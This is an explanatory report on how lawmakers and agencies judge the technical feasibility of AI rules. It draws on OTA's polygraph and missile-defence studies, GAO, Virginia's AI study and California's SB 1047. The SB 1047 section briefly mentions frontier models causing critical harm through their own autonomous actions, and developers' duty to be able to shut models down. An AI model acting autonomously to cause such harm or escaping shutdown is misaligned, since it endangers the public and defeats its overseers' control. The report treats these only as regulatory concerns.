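# How legislatures and agencies judge whether AI rules are technically feasible

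## What technical feasibility means and when it is judged

A rule on artificial intelligence (AI) is technically feasible if engineers know how to do what it requires. *Understanding AI Legislation*, a project of the Center for Technological Responsibility at Brown University, counted more than 1,000 pieces of AI-related legislation introduced in the US Congress and state legislatures between January 2023 and January 2025. Some proposals, in the United States and elsewhere, would require companies to mark machine-generated pictures, explain automated decisions or prove which country an exported chip is running in. Legislatures can enact any of these even if nobody has built the necessary tool and nobody could measure whether a company had complied.

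*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warned that the technical tools needed to carry out policy proposals are often lacking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed the main policy instruments that rely on controlling computing hardware and found that they assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

The most useful definitions come from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford University. The paper defines technical feasibility as the availability of "consensus technical and engineering solutions" for implementing a proposal. Because the definition requires consensus, a method that works in one laboratory but that other experts dispute does not qualify. Feasibility also changes over time, so any statement that a duty is infeasible needs a date.

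Institutional feasibility is the government's own capacity to develop a rule and apply it. A rule can be technically feasible without being institutionally feasible. In 2020, a US executive order directed federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use, which takes no new technology. Yet about 30 Stanford students had needed more than a year to compile an earlier inventory, and Guha and colleagues report that at best half of the agencies with demonstrable AI uses published the required inventory. Customs and Border Protection declined to classify its facial scanning as AI.

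The Stanford group sets aside political feasibility, meaning whether a legislature would pass the measure, as a separate matter. Cost is also separate from technical feasibility, at least in principle. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024, could account for up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. A company may be unable to afford that even if its engineers know exactly how to comply. But cost and technical feasibility can overlap. Under technical feasibility, Guha and colleagues discuss duties to explain every prediction, which could become prohibitively expensive for a platform that makes millions of predictions a day.

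### How a duty can be infeasible

Sometimes the technology a rule requires does not exist or does not work reliably enough. When the Stanford group wrote, experts disagreed about whether AI-generated text could be reliably watermarked (marked with a hidden, machine-readable signal). Sometimes there is no reliable way to check compliance. The AI Act regulates training data, which developers often get from outside suppliers. Marino and Lane note that verifying a supplier's account of the data without direct access to it is still an open problem.

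In other cases, of which fairness is the standard example, engineers have plenty of methods but don't agree on what the goal means. Many companies follow a guideline of the US employment regulator, under which a hiring process looks discriminatory if a protected group's selection rate is less than 80% of the majority's. An employer that hires 50 of every 100 majority applicants and 35 of every 100 minority applicants has a ratio of 70%, which is below the threshold. But there are many other definitions of fairness, and mathematicians have proved that some of them cannot all hold at once. Better engineering will not settle which definition of "fair" applies in a statute.

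Meeting a duty can also require compromising something else the law protects. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, an auditor needs to know people's ethnicity, but privacy rules restrict the collection of that information. When a US president ordered agencies to assess the equity of their programmes, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered them, according to Guha and colleagues.

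These problems call for different remedies. Research and time may produce a missing technology. If a goal is disputed, the legislature needs to define it, and if goals conflict, someone needs to decide which one gives way.

### A duty to explain every decision

Suppose a legislature requires every AI system to explain its decisions, so that a bank's software must give reasons when it refuses a loan. Guha and colleagues use this requirement to illustrate all three problems. Existing methods struggle to explain the most advanced systems. Experts disagree about the methods and have little consensus on how to measure interpretability. Making a system easier to explain may also make it less accurate.

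Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, goes further and argues that some versions of the duty are mathematically impossible to meet. Rao treats an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* meant to give the same outputs. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. People can understand functions only up to some limit of complexity.

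The core of the proof is that if *g* gave the same output as *f* on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K(f)* could not be greater than *K(g)*. Any explanation significantly simpler than the system must therefore differ from it on at least one input. More generally, each level of tolerated error sets a minimum complexity for the explanation, and no explanation can satisfy a law that requires both that accuracy and less complexity. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error all at once.

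How much this rules out depends on the assumptions, which are strong.

- *The explanation has to imitate the whole system.* A refused borrower wants to know about one decision. Rao's own analysis is much more hopeful here: close to a single input, one constant answer can be accurate enough, while the complexity of explaining the whole system can grow exponentially with the number of input features.
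- *Program length stands in for human difficulty.* This is a rough proxy. A very short program can behave in ways nobody can follow, and a long list of familiar rules can be easy to read.
- *The unavoidable error is more than negligible.* The proof guarantees a mismatch on one input, which might be one loan applicant among millions. Rao states that the error becomes non-negligible as the system outgrows human understanding, but the bound behind that step is just the smallest possible distance between a right output and a wrong one. It does not grow with the system, and for a score on a continuous scale it can be close to zero.

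So the theorem shows that a law can't be satisfied if it requires a simple and perfectly faithful explanation of every system, but few laws require that. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may contain a contradiction, since it requires systems to stay accurate while being transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But "sufficient" transparency sets no limit on error, and the contradiction appears only if a regulator or court reads such a limit into it. Rao advises legislators to state what the explanation is for and how much error is acceptable.

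### Where the doubt arises and what the law does with it

Feasibility can come up at any point in the life of a rule. Officials or legislators' staff consider it when they draft the text, and committee members consider it when they hear witnesses and vote on amendments. Ministries and agencies ask about it in consultations and again in rulemaking, when they fill in details that a statute left open. After adoption, companies and inspectors learn whether the rule is feasible by trying to apply it. The evidence improves at each stage, but officials have less freedom to act on it, because an agency that writes detailed rules usually cannot delete a duty the legislature has enacted.

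Questions about feasibility can come up late, as they did in South Korea. Its AI Framework Act became law in January 2025 and took effect on January 22, 2026. In October 2025 the ministry in charge was still consulting on the decree that would spell out the duties. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, pointed out that the decree and 400 pages of guidelines would not be final before December. It asked for a moratorium on enforcement of at least six months and preferably a year. The association objected to the lack of time and did not call the duties impossible in that request.

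The same Act contains a feasibility clause, wording that limits a duty to what is technically feasible. The clause applies to "high-impact" AI, which includes student assessment in schools, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* summarises the duty as requiring operators to have a plan for explaining a system's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline, "within technically feasible limits". Anguk Law Offices, a Seoul firm, also reads the clause as requiring no explanation beyond what is technically possible. A clause like this lets the duty expand as methods improve, without a new vote. But someone must later decide what was feasible for a given system, and the company that knows the system best has a strong incentive to say that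 little was.

A legislature that expects the technology to arrive can set a later start date. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2026 the EU moved the dates of several duties for high-risk AI systems. A legislature can also order a study and delay the duty until the findings are available, which is cautious but also an easy way to shelve a proposal.

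Legislators can also write a narrower duty. The AI Act requires a summary of training data rather than a record of every item. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which tries to turn the Act's requirements into automatic software tests, notes that technical writing often mistakes this for a duty to document every item, and corrects the same error in its own earlier version. Documenting every item in a collection of a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is infeasible, but the Act does not require it, so feasibility objections sometimes concern a duty that is not in the law.

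Finally, lawmakers or agencies can withdraw a rule, which is the hardest response to interpret. For example, the US government rescinded its AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on advanced chips, before it took effect, but the rescission alone does not show whether the reason was engineering, trade or diplomacy.

### Attempts to score feasibility

Several groups have tried to grade AI legislation systematically, but most of them measure something other than feasibility. The Center for Technological Responsibility assessed 23 bills using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bill requires an impact assessment. None of its published sample questions is about whether companies could meet the duties. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses language models to score bills from 0 to 100 on weighted criteria. For the testing criterion, the model receives a list of typical phrases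 such as "shall conduct testing", so a bill could score well even if it required a test that nobody has designed yet.

The framework by Prabhakar and colleagues, from August 2026, does ask the question directly: can the policy's technical requirements be implemented "with current or near-future technology"? Evaluators choose one of five levels:

| Score | Technical feasibility of the policy's requirements |
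|---|---|
| 1 | Largely unimplementable with current technology |
| 2 | Most are technically challenging or impractical |
| 3 | A notable number are feasible, others are challenging |
| 4 | Most are feasible |
| 5 | All are feasible with current or near-future technology |

Staff, funding and authority have their own criteria, so institutional feasibility is scored separately. But technical feasibility barely affects the overall score. It is one of four items under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in one of five equally weighted categories, so under the default weights it counts for 1/120 of the total. A national policy with largely unimplementable requirements would still score about 4.97 out of 5 if it got top marks on everything else.

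The five levels also have gaps. Every requirement counts equally, so a law whose one central duty is impossible can score a 4 if its many minor duties are easy. The levels don't specify a date for "near-future." Evaluators must support each score with a provision in an official document, but a provision cannot show that a technology works. Prabhakar and colleagues say their method assesses policy as written and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes. They have not yet had several evaluators apply it to complete national policies, so nobody knows how closely two experts would agree on a feasibility score.

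Judging a rule one requirement at a time seems more promising. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) does this with two checklists for public procurement, sorting the requirements into those that experts can check now, those that need technical innovation and those that need help from other disciplines. A drafter can use the result to find the sentence that needs work.

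### When feasibility decided the outcome

Companies have an interest in calling a duty impossible, and governments may prefer to call a rule "not yet feasible" rather than "too unpopular". Showing that feasibility decided a case therefore requires three things.

1. *An official reason.* The body that made the decision must have given technical infeasibility as a ground, for instance in a committee report or a veto message. A lobbyist's letter is not enough.
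2. *A matching change in the text.* If officials doubted that watermarks work in text, an exemption for text fits the reason. An exemption for small firms points to cost.
3. *No better rival explanation.* Lobbying, expense, a change of government or a trade dispute might have produced the same result anyway.

CCIA's request for a delay shows why the last condition matters. CCIA argued that firms need time to develop procedures, train personnel and build technical capabilities into products, but only the last of these is an engineering task. A government that granted such a delay might have been responding to any of these needs, or just to pressure. When another explanation fits the outcome equally well, we can conclude at most that feasibility contributed.

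Legislatures and agencies get their evidence on feasibility in nine main ways:

- Technology assessment offices write studies for a legislature on what a technology can do.
- Expert panels give a collective judgement, for example on compute thresholds, the quantities of training computation above which a model falls under a rule.
- Fellows and staff technologists advise lawmakers and agencies from the inside.
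- Public comment brings in written views on a draft from companies, researchers and citizens.
- Companies contribute what they alone know about their products.
- Laboratory researchers build a proposed method and try to break it.
- Government institutes test AI models themselves.
- Standards bodies try to turn legal duties into technical specifications.
- Experience after adoption shows what companies and inspectors manage to do in practice.

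## Technology assessment offices

Technology assessments cover what a technology can do, its likely effects and the options open to lawmakers. Researchers prepare them by reading published studies, interviewing specialists and holding expert meetings, but run no experiments. The best-known office that produced them was the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. OTA closed long before legislatures began to regulate AI, but enough time has passed to see what became of its studies.

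Congress wanted the Office of Technology Assessment because it depended on the executive branch for technical advice. Officials who proposed a programme were often the only experts who testified about it. In the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' expertise.

### How OTA made a study

An OTA study began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, from OTA's governing board, or from its director after consulting the board, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service. The board, which approved and oversaw the studies, had twelve voting members, six senators and six representatives, with each group split evenly between the parties. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, note that OTA received many more requests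 than it could take on.

Staff then defined the question, hired contractors and recruited an outside advisory panel. OTA could demand information from any executive agency, but the law barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it could judge a technology only on evidence others had produced. Outside reviewers, often including the agencies and industries concerned, commented on drafts. OTA alone was responsible for the final report, which went to the committee and, unless it was secret, to the public. The report laid out policy options with their advantages and drawbacks but did not recommend one.

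OTA's full assessments took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. It also wrote shorter background papers and technical memoranda, and produced about 750 publications in all. Its annual budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. For most of its last decade it had 143 permanent staff, the legal maximum.

### A study of lie detectors

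In 1983 the Reagan administration sought to use polygraphs much more widely on government employees. A presidential directive let agencies require a test when they investigated leaks, and the Defense Department proposed screening people with access to highly classified material, whether or not anyone suspected them. In February, before these moves, Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, had asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the scientific evidence that polygraphs work. They did not ask about privacy, ethics or whether the tests were useful in other ways.

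The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the evidence on polygraphs in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). Its twelve-member panel included academic psychologists, the president of a polygraph firm and a trade union official. The FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department were among those that supplied information or reviewed drafts. For criminal investigations, OTA found ten field studies and fourteen simulations that met minimum scientific standards. In the field studies, examiners correctly identified 86.3% of guilty people on average, but they also judged 19.1% of innocent people to be lying, an error rate that ranged from 0 to 75% across studies. OTA concluded that the evidence did not support any single accuracy figure. For employee screening, it found only four relevant studies, none of which had tested validity for the purposes the administration proposed.

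In its *Conclusions* chapter, OTA also showed why screening would produce many false accusations even if the test were very good. Suppose a polygraph is right about 95% of guilty people and 95% of innocent people, and 50 of 1,000 employees are guilty. It will flag about 47 guilty employees and about 47 innocent ones. If only one employee in 1,000 is guilty, it will flag that person and about 50 innocent colleagues. In general, if a share *b* of the group is guilty and the test has accuracy *a*, the share of flagged people who are really guilty is

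*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)),

which is about 2% in the second example. The rarer the offence, the less a positive result means.

OTA's findings strengthened a case that Brooks's committee was already making against the administration's polygraph policies. The committee had decided in 1965, and again in 1976, that science did not support the polygraph. In July 1983, Brooks obtained an amendment blocking the Defense Department's plan, before OTA presented its findings in October. In November the committee relied partly on OTA when it concluded, in *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), that the new policies should not go ahead. It also objected that the directive would have made many officials submit their writings for government review for the rest of their lives. Reagan withdrew the polygraph order in February 1984 after what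 the Los Angeles Times, in *Reagan Held Unaware of Lie Test Scope*, called a congressional uproar.

The intelligence agencies replied with anecdotal evidence. The CIA's *SECOM Report on Polygraph* (1984) gave 49 accounts of tests that had produced important security information. These accounts do not contradict OTA, because a machine can frighten people into admissions without detecting lies. The National Security Agency had told OTA that it most valued what people disclosed in the interviews before and after the test.

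### From the study to the 1988 law

OTA's findings had a clearer influence on the rules for private employers. Senator Edward Kennedy opened a June 1987 Senate hearing by quoting OTA's conclusion that there was very little evidence for polygraph screening (Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, *Polygraphs in the Workplace*, 1987). Congress then passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. The Act stopped most private employers from testing job applicants or checking workers at random, but still let them test a worker whom they reasonably suspected of a theft or other crime. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, estimated that the Act eliminated 85% of the tests then being given.

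OTA's evidence contributed to the polygraph ban but cannot explain it alone. The bill's sponsors gave inaccuracy as a reason, and the text fits OTA's findings, since it bans screening, for which OTA found almost no evidence, and permits tests in specific investigations, for which it found some. But there were other strong reasons for the ban. Unions and the American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned against the tests, and New York's attorney general, Robert Abrams, told the Senate about workers questioned on their sexual habits and women sexually abused during examinations. The exemptions are also hard to explain on grounds of accuracy. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants* reported that drug companies, security guard firms and all levels of government were exempt, even though government screening was the very use OTA had been asked to examine.

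People who cited OTA gave less attention to its caveats than to its conclusions. Abrams applied the 19% error rate to nearly two million workplace polygraph tests a year and said that at least 400,000 honest people had been branded liars. The rate would give at most 380,000, and only if everyone tested was honest. It also came from criminal investigations, and OTA had warned against applying results from one use to another. In the final Senate debate, Kennedy cited OTA for the claim that 25% of examiners' conclusions were wrong, although OTA had refused to give an overall rate in its 1983 study.

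### Missile defence and the end of OTA

Analysts take a greater risk when they conclude that a president's favourite project won't work. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shield the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles. According to the Washington Monthly, the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, wrote OTA's first paper on it and concluded that the chance of success was too remote to guide national policy. The Defense Department formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors", according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, a 1984 critique by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. OTA's director chose three analysts to review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it. Heritage described them as unsympathetic to strategic defence.

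OTA returned to the subject with *SDI* (1988), which examined whether anyone could write the necessary software. After almost two years of work, OTA concluded that software for destroying thousands of warheads probably could not be produced in the foreseeable future. It also thought the system likely to "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a nuclear attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*. This was an unusually blunt judgement of technical feasibility in the strict sense. No particular law is known to have followed from it. The government eventually abandoned the original plan, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and that is enough to explain the decision.

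Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections and cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the following year. People still disagree about the reasons for the cut.

Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said that OTA's reports too often appeared well after Congress had made its decision. Other critics thought the office was partisan. Senator Jesse Helms called its missile defence work "pernicious and distorted", and Democrats had controlled the House for OTA's entire existence, so Republicans had some reason to wonder whether it mainly answered Democrats' questions. Yet the Heritage paper that alleged bias also praised OTA's quality controls, and two senior Republican senators, Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley, defended the office in 1995. Grassley credited it with saving $368 million on a computer purchase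 by the Social Security Administration.

Graves and Schuman give most weight to a third explanation, that OTA was an easy cut. The new majority had promised to shrink government and wanted to start with Congress. OTA took less than 1% of the legislative budget, served committee chairs rather than ordinary members, and so had few defenders. The best evidence for this view comes from OTA's opponents. A Heritage witness told Congress that the office did "good work and useful work" but that closing it would give Republicans the moral authority to cut elsewhere. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could do the same work. Complaints about speed and bias made the cut easier to defend, but they don't seem to have been the main reason. An attempt to move a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service failed.

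### The team at the Government Accountability Office

Some of OTA's work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO began with a trial assessment of biometric border controls in 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019, at Congress's urging, it set up a separate team for science, technology assessment and analytics. The team started with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140. According to the Washington Monthly, it had 150 by 2023, including engineers, computer scientists and nuclear physicists.

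Like OTA, the team offers options and leaves the choice to lawmakers. It has no board of legislators, and as of 2023 it did not use outsiders as co-authors or put its studies through full peer review. Its authors meet a group of experts once and then consult them informally. The team writes long assessments, including on AI, and two-page "spotlights" that a member can take into a debate.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a $280 billion package to support the semiconductor industry and research, shows how hard it is to measure the GAO team's influence. The team's specialists compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees, and the final law reflected many of their suggestions. But the 39-page report mostly collected already published ideas and the views of unnamed experts, and it came late in the drafting. The team's director, John Neumann, told the Washington Monthly that its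 influence on the Act was probably limited.

GAO's team had a much more visible effect on a government purchase. The Department of Homeland Security planned to replace its air monitors for biological attacks with a system that would use machine-learning software to interpret sensor readings. In 2021 the team reported that inherent limits in the underlying technologies could lead to even more false alarms than the existing monitors raised. The department agreed and withdrew the programme, at least for the time being. In this case a desk study did stop an AI system on grounds of feasibility, but the department was deciding whether to continue its own project, which is simpler than a legislature deciding what private companies must do.

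GAO also comments on bills before they become public. It gave Congress technical help more than 1,100 times in 2024, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025), an article for an advocacy group that wants OTA back. The figure covers all of GAO and includes reviews of draft legislation, data analyses and questions for hearing witnesses. If GAO has ever persuaded a drafter to drop an unworkable AI requirement, it may well have been in one of these exchanges, which leave little public record.

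### Parliamentary offices in Europe

The German parliament's technology assessment office published a study of ChatGPT within about six months of the chatbot's launch in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. An outside research institute runs the office under contract, so it can draw on academics who already know a subject. The study explained how language models work, where people might use them and what the consequences might be. A general study like this gives legislators useful background but doesn't test whether companies can carry out a particular clause.

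The British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology relies more on short briefings, which its staff write after consulting specialists and then send out for review. These suit a member who needs to understand a technology quickly, but they are typically only a few pages long, which leaves little room to examine conflicting test results. At the European Parliament, a panel of members chooses subjects and commissions many of the studies from outside researchers. The European Parliament is in principle the best placed of the three to check an AI duty in advance, since the AI Act passed through it.

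### Virginia's AI study

In Virginia, where the legislature has far less money, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science consists of twelve state legislators. In 2024 Senator Lashrecse Aird proposed a bill that would have made public bodies assess their AI systems for unlawful discrimination before and after introducing them, report an inventory every year and follow statewide policies. It would also have created a commission on AI. The estimated cost was about $222,000 a year. The legislature replaced all this with an order to study the subject, which had no estimated cost.

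The study (Palissery 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) appeared in November 2024, before its deadline. Palissery was a doctoral student in biology and medicine who had spent the summer as a fellow in Aird's office. The study explains machine learning with pictures of cats and dogs, surveys other states' laws and summarises the Virginia bills that the legislature had referred to the commission. It offers four options: write the state's existing AI policy into law, create an advisory committee, regulate AI use by public and private bodies, and require companies to get consent before collecting personal data.

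The report gives the government's cost of enforcing several of the bills, which bears on institutional feasibility. One bill would have made it fraud to create or sell a realistic AI-generated image or recording of a real person without disclosing that AI was used. The attorney general expected enforcement to cost $63,358 a year. The summary does not discuss how investigators would recognise undisclosed AI content, although the disclosure requirement would be hard to enforce if they could not.

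The first option, putting Virginia's AI policy into law, raises a similar difficulty. The policy forbids agencies to use "black box" AI for approvals or decisions. Palissery explains elsewhere in the report that people call machine-learning models black boxes because even developers do not understand how the models choose the features they rely on. Read literally, then, the policy might exclude most modern AI from government decisions. The legislature would need to know whether any existing method of explaining a model would satisfy the rule, but the report recommends the option without examining this question.

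There is no documented case, in Virginia, Washington or the three European parliaments, of lawmakers changing an AI provision because a technology assessment office found it infeasible. Informal advice may have had such an effect without leaving a record. Many recommendations are also too broad for their influence to be traced. For example, the third option in Palissery's report is so broad that if Virginia later regulates AI in some form, nobody could tell whether the report was the cause.

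### Why desk studies fail

Delay is the most familiar problem, but it is not inevitable. OTA took about eight and a half months from the polygraph request to the hearing, half its usual time, because the committee had asked one narrow question and researchers had already published studies on it. For a new AI duty, such studies often don't exist. If nobody has tested a proposed method, an office that is not allowed to run a laboratory can only report that the evidence is missing.

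A study can also go out of date soon after it is published. Palissery wrote in 2024 that generative AI "cannot use logic or reason through queries". Anyone who relied on that claim two years later would misjudge what AI systems can do. Offices therefore need to date their findings and revisit them, particularly when a legislature plans to delay a requirement until the technology is ready.

Another weakness is that these offices often list options without giving a verdict. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University has defended the practice, arguing that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do. That is a good reason not to recommend a policy, but an office can still state clearly whether a technology works, as OTA did with lie detectors and missile software. A legislator considering whether to require watermarks on AI-generated pictures needs to know how often a watermark survives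 cropping, and gains little from a list of options that includes mandatory watermarks, voluntary watermarks and more research.

Blunt verdicts can antagonize the people these offices advise, who also fund them. GAO is careful about this. Don Kettl, a scholar of public administration, told the Washington Monthly that its staff are skilled at narrowing awkward requests from members or leaving them in a queue. He repeated a joke that the conclusion of the average GAO report is that there has been progress but more improvement is needed.

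GAO also came under political pressure, despite its caution. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved cutting its budget by $396.5 million, or 49%, and the committee's chairman said this would curb the agency's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". GAO had recently angered the administration by investigating whether it was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved. The head of GAO warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress, and officials feared for its technology assessments. Congress did not adopt the cut, and the spending law it passed in November 2025 kept GAO's 2026 budget at about the 2025 level, roughly $812 million.

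Congress could also reopen OTA without a new statute, because it never repealed the old one. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget included no money for it. A review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration advised strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that the academy thought a revived OTA would be a strong source of advice, but hard to establish and still exposed to the kind of political attack that had closed the first one. In May 2025, 34 representatives requested the same amount to reopen it.

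## Expert panels: California's frontier AI bills

A government without a permanent assessment office can convene a temporary panel of experts to answer a single question. California did this after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill meant to prevent disasters caused by frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The panel reported in June 2025, and that September the legislature passed a much narrower bill, SB 53. Legislative staff recorded what changed between the bills and often why, so it is possible to check how much the experts' advice influenced SB 53.

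### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the state Senate 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol and build the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) describes this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused by cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or the model's autonomous actions. The bill banned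 the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

A later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the bill's other provisions. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and updated the definition of a covered model. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence.

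### Which objections were about feasibility

The closest thing to a true feasibility objection came from a coalition of industry groups in May 2024. The bill then exempted developers who could rule out that their model had a "hazardous capability" or came close to having one. The coalition's letter, published by the trade association SIIA (2024), called the bill's standards "overbroad, vague, and impractical".

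The critics had a case on this point. A test can show that a model helps people build a weapon, but if the model gives no such help during the test, the testers may have asked the wrong questions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the report of Newsom's panel, still described evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc" a year later. The version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom asked for reasonable measures and reasonable efforts, which developers could meet with imperfect tests. But it kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and experts had no agreed way to measure that risk.

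The shutdown duty was easier to meet than it sounds, because the bill required a shutdown only of copies under the developer's control. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. That left a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A developer who misjudges the risk of releasing an open model can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Whether a state should discourage such releases is a policy question that better engineering would only partly settle.

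Other objections would apply even if every duty were easy to carry out. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the penalty could be $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence. Someone who thinks those sums too high is objecting to how the bill assigns liability for accidents, and may not doubt that developers can write a safety protocol.

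### The veto

In a message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computation. He argued that smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He refused to accept a law that lacked what he called "an empirical trajectory analysis", which seems to mean evidence about how fast AI capabilities are growing and in what direction.

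Newsom pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, but he did not discuss the shutdown duty, the audits or the state of safety testing. Economic worries are therefore at least as well documented as scientific ones, and there is no documented finding that developers could not comply. The bill's supporters replied that the governor could have raised his points while the legislature still had time to amend the text.

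### What a compute threshold measures

Newsom's complaint about computation deserves a closer look, because legislators keep returning to this measure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. Engineers usually estimate it as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, or word fragment, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

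6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the AI Act by default treats a model as posing systemic risk. But it is only about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used. To reach California's threshold with the same data, the developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

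Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues note that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, that developers can estimate it before training starts, and that whoever runs the data centre may be able to check the figure. An early estimate is particularly important for a bill like SB 1047, because some of its duties applied before training, when there was no finished model to test and no users to count. Newsom wanted the law to take account of a system's actual risks, but a duty that begins before training cannot depend on a risk that can only be measured afterwards.

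The number can become a poor measure of what legislators care about. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of them, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds, although the model might lose far less than nine-tenths of its ability. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers have also shifted some computation from training to use, by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and the threshold doesn't count this. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, raises the question of whether the larger model's training should count too.

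Danger also depends on who can use a model and for what. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators are drawn to compute and model size because they are easy to define and measure, but that they are often poor proxies for harm. The researchers would regulate particular uses of AI and rely sparingly on technical proxies.

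Bommasani and colleagues reach the milder conclusion that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A regulator can examine and clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but the filter would miss a dangerous model below the compute threshold, which was Newsom's worry.

### The governor's working group

Newsom announced the new expert effort together with the veto, Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). He asked three people to lead what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

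The choice of leaders was open to criticism. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Li had spoken out against SB 1047, so the governor had picked a critic of the bill to help decide what should replace it. The 24 outside reviewers were more varied, and included Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, a large expert survey of AI risks, and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the sceptical blog *AI Snake Oil*. But the reviewers could only comment on a draft, and the governor's chosen leaders decided how to use their comments.

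The group relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report for current capabilities and risks, and drew policy lessons from history. It ran no experiments and tested no models itself. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies had known more about climate change than they disclosed. The group used such cases to argue that governments should make AI developers publish what they know and let outsiders check it, an approach it called "trust but verify". Historical cases can't show whether an auditor can detect a dangerous capability, though they can support a general policy of disclosure.

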